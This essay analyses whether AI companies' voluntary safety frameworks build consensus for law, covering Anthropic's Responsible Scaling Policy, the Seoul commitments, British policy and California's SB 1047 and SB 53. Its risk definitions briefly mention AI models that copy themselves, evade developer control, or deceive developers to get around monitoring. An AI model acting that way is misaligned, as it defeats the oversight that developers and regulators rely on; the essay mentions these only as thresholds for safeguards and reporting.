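# Can voluntary AI safety frameworks build the consensus that binding regulation needs?

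## What voluntary safety frameworks are and how they were meant to lead to law

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out, without being legally required to, how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The companies that write them build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines such frameworks by the developer's advance commitment to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

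The people who devised these documents expected company promises to become common practice and then law. That requires broad agreement, which can take three forms. Consensus on terms means that companies, lawmakers and the public use the same concepts. Consensus on the risk means they believe the same thing about the danger, and consensus on a rule means they support the same binding measure. Any of these can exist without the others. A senator and an executive can both talk fluently about capability thresholds while one expects an AI-assisted bioweapon next year and the other thinks the idea is science fiction. Two equally frightened people can want opposite laws, one a ban on larger models and the other a national programme to build them first.

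### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. The company based the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the next set becomes necessary. Some safeguards govern how a model is used, and others protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with a copy can run.

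| Level | What the model can do | Protecting the weights | Controlling use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program) | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting faults |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or acts autonomously at a low level | Security that would probably stop non-state thieves and make theft expensive for states | Expert testers try and fail to extract dangerous help; software detects misuse |
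| ASL-4 | Left open in 2023 | Left open | Left open |

Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it scored 50 percent across a list of tasks that test whether it can copy itself and gather resources, or if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. The second threshold, which covers biological weapons, depends on judgement.

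A model also counted as ASL-3 if it could reach either threshold after extra work costing less than 1 percent as much as its original training. Anthropic's reason was that someone who stole the weights could cheaply retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the tests had to measure what the model could do without them.

The tests also have to happen before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic promised to run them every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a training run would have needed without improvements in method. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so if danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 10. A model that passes 10 units just after one test would be tested again at about 40, still short of 60. This works if the tests track the distance to danger, but Anthropic conceded that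 nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

If a model triggers a test and the protections for its weights are ready, Anthropic switches them on and training continues. If they are not ready, training stops while staff work out how dangerous the model is. If they decide that the test was too cautious, the company writes new tests, amends the policy and resumes training. If they decide that the model is close to the next level, the pause lasts until the company has defined that level and built the protections. If the model has already gone past that level, the company locks down the weights and its leaders consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause.

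This left the company a good deal of discretion. Its own staff were to decide whether an alarming result meant danger or an overcautious test, and its board could change the policy after consulting a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. ASL-4 was still undefined, though the policy offered early guesses at what might count, such as a model that could keep copying itself in the real world or one that would greatly boost a malicious AI programme. Anthropic likened the exercise to building an airplane while flying it. It expected its guesses to change and promised to settle the definition before training its first ASL-3 model.

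A voluntary safety framework is essentially an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The capability is coaching a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and sets the threshold at something like a 10 percent chance of success. The safeguards must reliably stop even a determined user from getting that advice, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights. In his example, a developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it.

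### The steps from a promise to a law

Much of the original design came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what a good policy should cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It also explained why voluntary policies might matter to lawmakers. Companies could draft them quickly, outsiders could compare and criticize them, and regulators would eventually inherit tested procedures and people who knew how to run them.

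Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, described the theory similarly that autumn, and Anthropic gave its own account years later. Together, these accounts form a chain of six steps.

1. *A company states a threshold.* Nobody outside the company has to agree to anything. Anthropic (2026), looking back, described the hoped-for effect as an internal forcing function: if safeguards are a condition of launching a model, a growing organisation will hurry to build them.
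2. *Rivals copy it.* This takes consensus on terms among companies. When it announced the policy, Anthropic spoke of a "race to the top", in which the wish to keep scaling pushes competitors to solve safety problems.
3. *Lawmakers adopt the terms.* The same consensus now has to reach governments, and by the autumn of 2023 it had begun to. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, the company welcomed that government's support for the idea. A law at this stage can be a disclosure duty: a legal duty to write, publish and follow a framework or to report incidents, with the content largely left to the company.
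4. *A model crosses the threshold.* This is a finding, so it needs no consensus, but it does need tests that can deliver one.
5. *The evidence persuades outsiders.* Here the theory needs consensus on the risk, among people who did not run the tests and may have reasons to doubt those who did.
6. *Binding rules follow.* This takes consensus on a rule. The strong form is a safeguard mandate, a legal duty to reach a stated level of protection, or to stop development or release until it is reached.

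Step 4 is hard because nobody can run the ideal test. As Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment paper, that test would give novices an AI model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Most evaluators instead set the model a much easier test, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails is probably safe in that respect, but a strong model could pass without being dangerous. Step 5 needs someone to establish that a model is dangerous, which these easier tests cannot do.

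Lawmakers could also act before any model crosses a capability threshold. In Karnofsky's sketch of a timeline, companies spend a year or two trying out commitments, then formal standards and outside audits arrive, and lawmakers can regulate from about the two-year mark, using whatever has proved practical. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, likewise describes governments seeing company policies at work and turning them into "hard regulation" well before a model could threaten to take over. He compared this to a problem governments already know, in which 80 percent of an industry has committed to a standard, the rest press ahead without it, and regulation is the obvious remedy.

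Anthropic's 2026 account includes this shortcut but relies more on the long route. Anthropic had planned to use the evidence from a crossed threshold to urge other companies and governments to act. It had also expected the highest levels to require safeguards that no single company could achieve, such as protection against misuse by states, and hoped that by then "the world would clearly see the dangers". (It concluded in the same document that the thresholds had mostly failed to produce consensus about risks.) So when a government passes a disclosure duty, that is good evidence that step 3 works but very little evidence about step 5.

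The shortcut still depends on political will. A legislator who doubts the danger has little reason to require an expensive safeguard, even if thorough industry testing has shown it to be practical. The designers' answer was to make the safeguards conditional.

### Why a conditional promise might unite people who disagree

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on making AI systems more capable, backed by regulation. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if people built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on the current path. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

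But Karnofsky saw no coalition for such a pause. Some people thought the dangers were far off or ridiculous. Others thought they were real but manageable, and wanted more advanced models to do safety research on. Still others thought they were real but small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky argued that all of these people should be able to support a promise to pause under stated conditions, and he expected that this broader agreement would mean "an easier time getting well-designed, well-enforced regulation".

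The expected cost of the promise is the cost of the safeguards multiplied by the probability that a model ever reaches the threshold. A sceptic who thinks that probability is tiny expects to pay for little beyond the tests, while a worried person who thinks it is large expects real protection soon, so each can sign for reasons that the other rejects. Hubinger argued that timing also helps, because companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have. Even defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download, lose nothing as long as the models stay below the threshold.

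A conditional commitment works as a way to get signatures, but the signatories agree only on what should follow if the danger appears. They have postponed their argument about the danger itself until the test results come in, when they will all have to accept the same results. METR recognised this dependence and said the argument holds provided the evaluations are accurate enough. A sceptic who signed because the promise seemed to require nothing also has a motive to dispute the test once the promise would require action.

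### The escape clause

A company that keeps its promise may also fall behind one that never made any. The designers' remedy was an escape clause that lets a company relax its commitments if competitors do not follow similar ones. METR set demanding conditions for using it. The company would have to believe that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks, and have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

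Anthropic wrote a narrower version into its first policy. It said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe and AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. Karnofsky's sample wording in the Carnegie Endowment paper a year later is much looser. It lets a company drop its commitments once a developer that does not share them is close to building more capable models, which describes ordinary competition.

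In all three versions the promise holds only while other developers are restrained or lag behind, so the scheme needs law to restrain them. METR's version also serves to warn lawmakers, because it requires a company to declare publicly that its work has become dangerous. Lawmakers could hardly ignore such a declaration, provided the company actually made it.

### The objections of 2023

Anthropic's policy and the ARC Evals introduction appeared a few weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and critics feared that ministers would take them as a model for law. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared them with the methods of older dangerous industries and found that they skipped the first step, which is to set how much risk is tolerable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires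 reactor designs to keep core damage to less than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic named capabilities but gave no probabilities. It called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world, and Campos pointed out that readers could not tell whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

He also complained that the policies included no systematic search for risks that nobody had thought of. He objected to the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", because it let any company carry on if it thought itself more responsible than its rivals, and every company thinks that. He granted that Anthropic's version was weaker than the one ARC Evals was offering.

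The point about probabilities is strong. A capability threshold specifies when a company should act, but not how much danger remains afterwards. Campos anticipated the objection that nobody had the data for such estimates. He pointed out that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had hardly any accidents to count, and learned to make estimates by making them. His own figures were much shakier, because they came from an informal poll of forecasters and safety researchers he knew. They put the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, still accepted part of the criticism. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" if it still left a 1 percent chance of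 extinction.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) argued that scaling policies let development continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must show that their plans are safe. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used for any single model at 10^24 operations, which he put at around the size of ChatGPT, and to demand positive evidence of safety for risky work below the cap. His criticism is fair for ordinary training under Anthropic's policy, because the company could keep scaling until a test indicated danger. At ASL-3, the burden of proof partly shifts to the company, which may release a model only after experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Miotti also claimed that these policies need not specify any response to a dangerous finding, but he was wrong about Anthropic's, which set out a response for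 each case.

Other critics doubted that a company could judge itself honestly under commercial pressure. Stilgoe, in *Figuring on Biggering*, wrote in the week of the summit that the proposals could not be trusted to give an honest assessment of AI risk. A commenter under Hubinger's post explained that a company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe feels the same competitive pressure while it decides whether to resume. Hubinger's remedy was for governments to make the policies mandatory, ideally in a stronger form. That concedes the critics' point and makes the whole plan depend on its last step, turning voluntary policies into law.

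The most serious worry about the theory was displacement, meaning that voluntary measures would reduce the demand for binding law and so prevent it. Akash Wasil complained in OMFIF (2023) that AI companies were not campaigning for laws to slow the race, and that their scaling policies formalized their belief that they could keep racing as long as they ran tests. A commenter on Christiano's post mentioned regulatory capture.

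In late October 2023, after feedback from worried readers, METR edited its introduction to make clear that it did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He expected them to make it easier, because they gave regulators information about existing practice and made serious precautions look legitimate. He admitted that he was no expert and was relying partly on his impression of what policy specialists thought.

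Karnofsky argued that the policies do little harm whether or not there is strong political support for strict rules. If there is, lawmakers will treat whatever industry already does as a minimum. If there is not, industry standards that include conditional pauses are far better than nothing. But he takes the level of political support as given, and the objection was that the policies would lower it by persuading officials that someone already had the problem under control. Studies of displacement in other industries bear on that question, but nobody in the 2023 exchange cited any.

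Much of the dispute rested on a disagreement about time. A commenter on Campos's post agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought the important question was whether modest rules now would make better rules easier later. The commenter expected that they would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep creating new chances to legislate. Campos thought there would be very little time to revise anything. He asked for evidence of any field or industry that had started with weak commitments and substantially raised them within five years. He could think of aviation, but that had taken decades and "crashes after crashes".

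## The Seoul commitments of 2024

Six months after the Bletchley Park summit, Britain and South Korea hosted another one, largely online, and asked the rest of the industry to adopt safety frameworks like those a few companies already had. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks by then, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The designers of the first frameworks had expected competition to spread them, but in Seoul two governments spread them by using publicity and setting a deadline.

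Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain what it would do if a model reached them, and publish all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The hardest promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not mitigate the risks, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported.

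These are if-then commitments in which each company chose its own capability X and its own safeguards Y. Governments meant to help define X. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the European Union aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. (China was not among them.) Their examples of severe risks were a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model that can evade human oversight. But the Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign even its general declaration.

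### Who published a framework

The signatories were an unusually broad group. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside France's Mistral AI, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu AI. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also signed. Nvidia, Magic (an American coding start-up) and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

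In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and xAI's framework was still a draft. METR counted the same twelve in December 2025. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also covers the other eight signatories. Six of them (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no such framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

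The number rose from three to twelve in about the nine months before the deadline and then stopped rising. This suggests that the summit influenced companies, since a general wish to imitate Anthropic would not have ended in February 2025. It also suggests that the pressure ended with the summit. The eight companies that missed the public deadline suffered no penalty. Counts after 2025 are harder to interpret because a Californian law has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

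### One word for several levels of danger

The frameworks cover much the same topics. The three that METR compared in 2024 all address biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and all call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. They agree less on how much capability is too much.

The table compares how five companies defined danger from biological weapons in the frameworks they had in force in autumn 2025. Some companies group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. "Uplift" means the extra help that a model gives.

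| Company | Name of the level | What reaches it | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using a weapon | Applies ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI | High | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Puts safeguards in place before release |
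| OpenAI | **Critical** | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could produce one with no human involved | Needs safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | **Critical** Capability Level, "CBRN uplift 1" | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reviews the case for safety before release |
| Meta | High | Significant help towards a listed catastrophe, without making it possible | Does not release the model |
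| Meta | **Critical** | The model uniquely enables a listed catastrophe | Stops development |
| xAI | No named level | The model answers one in twenty or more of the requests it should refuse | Improves the safeguards before release |

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta use "critical" for three different levels. At Google DeepMind, it is the point where a model starts to give serious help to a poorly equipped attacker, which is roughly where OpenAI puts "High". At OpenAI, it means a much more capable model, one that can help an expert invent something new. At Meta, it depends on whether the model makes possible a catastrophe that would otherwise have been out of reach. If a law required developers to halt work on any model that reached a critical level, but let each company apply its own definition, Google DeepMind would have to halt first, at a level where its own framework requires only a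 review before release.

The definitions also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools that people had in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Meta's definition covers only what a model "uniquely" enables, so its baseline changes as other models improve. Once other models can give the same help, a new one from Meta no longer enables anything uniquely, even if the danger to the public has grown.

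xAI's threshold is of another kind altogether, because it measures how often the finished model refuses. A company can meet it by training a very dangerous model to say no, and a thief with the weights could undo that training. xAI's figure is easier for an outsider to check than anyone else's, and I would call that a real advantage if it measured the danger.

Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. It listed cyberattack capability as something to investigate and said this capability might require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level begins when a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Meta described a similar event more concretely, as the fully automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice.

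The companies' thresholds for AI research differed more. These thresholds matter because a model that speeds up AI development could leave less time for every other precaution. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. OpenAI's was a model as useful as giving every one of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could easily be that useful without being able to replace an entry-level researcher, so it would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was that a model had already accelerated AI progress well beyond its historical rate, which a company can establish only afterwards. Meta and xAI set no threshold for AI research.

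Companies reached a limited consensus on terms. They share a list of dangers and a way of building a policy, but they have no common scale, so a regulator who wanted to compare models from two companies would have to create one.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

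Nearly all the companies were weak in three areas. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. On the risk of people losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Independent oversight was also scarce. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk.

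Campos complained about the first two weaknesses in 2023, before most of these frameworks existed. He also co-wrote the study, and its criteria follow a risk management framework that he and others proposed in 2025. The low scores therefore partly measure how far companies are from one critic's ideal, and readers who doubt that nuclear-style methods suit AI can discount them. The study also scored what companies wrote, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document.

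Some of its findings hold despite these doubts. Anyone can check that most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions weakened a commitment without a clear justification, and that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors.

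For the question of consensus, the study's most useful number is the peer ceiling, the score a company would earn if it matched the best company on every criterion. The ceiling is 54 percent, but it would be close to the best real score of 34 percent if the twelve companies had all adopted the same precautions. The 20-point gap means that different companies have adopted different precautions. It is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 percent and the median 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but much of AI risk analysis has yet to be worked out.

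### What a signature costs

Twelve companies with competing products and very different views of AI's dangers wrote the same kind of safety framework. This may be because they came to agree, or because agreeing required them to give up almost nothing.

The Seoul text made a conditional promise even easier for sceptics to accept than the original design had, because signatories could write the condition themselves. A company worried about the cost can set its threshold high, phrase it vaguely, or promise to develop the safeguards later. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague phrasing and postponed safeguards. Eight companies signed and then published no framework for severe risks, which shows that signing alone was easier than producing even a weak document.

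There is also a case for the commitments. Meta, which had long given away the weights of its models, committed in writing not to release any model above a certain level of risk. Even a loose written threshold gives employees and journalists a standard they can later hold the company to. A legislature can also attach penalties to a company's own framework, as California has done, so that breaking a voluntary commitment can cost the company money.

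A framework is poor evidence of what a company believes about the risk, since worried and sceptical companies can publish the same words. A costly decision, such as delaying a profitable model because it had crossed a risk threshold, would distinguish them. The number of frameworks is evidence that companies agree on terms, but not that they agree on the risk.

### South Korea's act

South Korea was the only one of the summit's two host governments to pass an AI law. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the summit, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the act deals with matters such as support for the industry, labels on AI-generated content and rules for AI in sensitive uses such as health care. One article covers the most powerful systems, which the government identifies chiefly by whether their training used at least 10^26 computing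 operations. Their developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

The act clearly resembles the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to identify, assess and manage risks across the life of a model. But South Korean lawmakers had been working on AI bills for years before the summit, and the same phrases were already common in risk management standards. If lawmakers borrowed anything from the Seoul text, it was the most generic part, because the act omits the ideas specific to that text: thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, a published framework, and a promise to stop.

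The duty is also light. The company decides how to manage its risks, and the highest fine under the act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In August 2026, after the act, it added voluntary national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) considered them closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

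### Britain's missing bill

Britain's plans came closer to the theory. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would come within a year and make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommended a narrow bill on frontier safety that would build on the voluntary commitments and leave thresholds, tests and reporting formats to expert authorities.

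The government had still not introduced the bill by December 2026. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stated that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, and the first was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Governments had set out to agree on such thresholds in Seoul two and a half years earlier. The MPs also wanted legal powers to inspect models and halt their deployment, mandatory incident reports, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

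On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this "a dangerous tipping point" and proposes an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under the compact, developers would report risks and incidents openly and let independent experts check their work. At home, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the AI Security Institute evaluate their models, but he announced no frontier AI bill.

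A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law outright. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he feared Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and that he opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

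That access came from voluntary cooperation and had never been secure. At Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to let the institute test models before release. Three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The magazine asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". By 2026 the institute was testing leading models regularly, but Washington could interrupt the arrangement. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and had dropped the request by October.

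This is displacement, but it did not happen because voluntary measures reassured officials, as critics had feared in 2023. The prime minister was still talking about a tipping point. Voluntary testing had given the government something valuable that it could lose by legislating. The committee used the same facts to argue for a law, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or action when a company and the institute disagree. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about Parliament's powers, and Reynolds offered no evidence that an American company would leave, but one might still sell its best models elsewhere rather than accept those terms.

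The government was not consistent about this. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that it had proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The effect of the clause would depend on whether Parliament passed it and ministers used it. In the same month, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. By the end of 2026, there was considerable consensus in Britain about the risk, but still no agreement on a rule to address it.

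### The Dumfries House Principles

Another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, appeared two days before Reynolds spoke. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then worked out ten principles in confidential talks. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the principles call for caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, AI that is safe and honest by design, and a fair distribution of its benefits and burdens.

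This is less precise than the Seoul commitments, in which companies accepted a deadline, a document to publish and a condition under which they would stop. "Caution at the frontier" contains nothing a regulator can test. Some news reports called the companies signatories, but the foundation describes them only as contributors, and it said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

The principles do not appear to have taken the place of the bill, although the two events were close together. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) had reported on 2 December, before the principles came out, that the government would seek international agreement before any dedicated law of its own. By then the promised bill was already about a year behind the schedule Kyle had given.

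## California and New York

California and New York made companies' own safety frameworks legally binding, as Britain had promised to do. They are the best evidence for the theory that voluntary frameworks build consensus for regulation, because their legislators wrote the companies' concepts into law. But both legislatures had first voted for a stronger measure, a ban on releasing dangerous models, and neither ban took effect.

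### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024, when very few companies had detailed frameworks. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill while considering its replacement.

The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a covered model, including cybersecurity, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and they would have been barred from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and decided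 which models the law should cover in future. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

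SB 1047 would have required companies both to have a safety framework and to put safeguards in place. A company could not have complied just by following its own framework, because a court could still have found the remaining risk unreasonable.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed the Seoul commitments that May. Those commitments let the companies define their own duty to stop, whereas the bill would have let a court define it. The companies also had reasons besides reluctance to be bound; OpenAI, for example, wanted federal rules instead of state rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's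 benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) calls unusual.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its scope. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law covering only the expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and for not being based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

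Newsom's objection about scope does not explain why, a year later, he signed a bill with the same computing threshold and an additional revenue threshold, which leaves out even more small developers. He could reply that crude targeting matters less in a law that only requires disclosure, but that would mean the real difference between the bills was what they required companies to do.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation, but it also called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "critical". By the autumn of 2024, the governor, the bill's author and a leading business lobby all said they wanted AI safety rules, but they disagreed about whether the state should be able to stop a model's release.

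### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those in later rounds of training. A large frontier developer also had revenues, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

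The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
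- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The California statute does not count information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model. This exception closes a gap in Meta's approach, since a company cannot excuse its model's output because rival models already produce it. Like the statute, Anthropic's first policy compared models with existing sources of information.

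A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models the company runs only internally. When it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

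The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The act defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company might therefore not have to report the theft under this act until somebody was injured.

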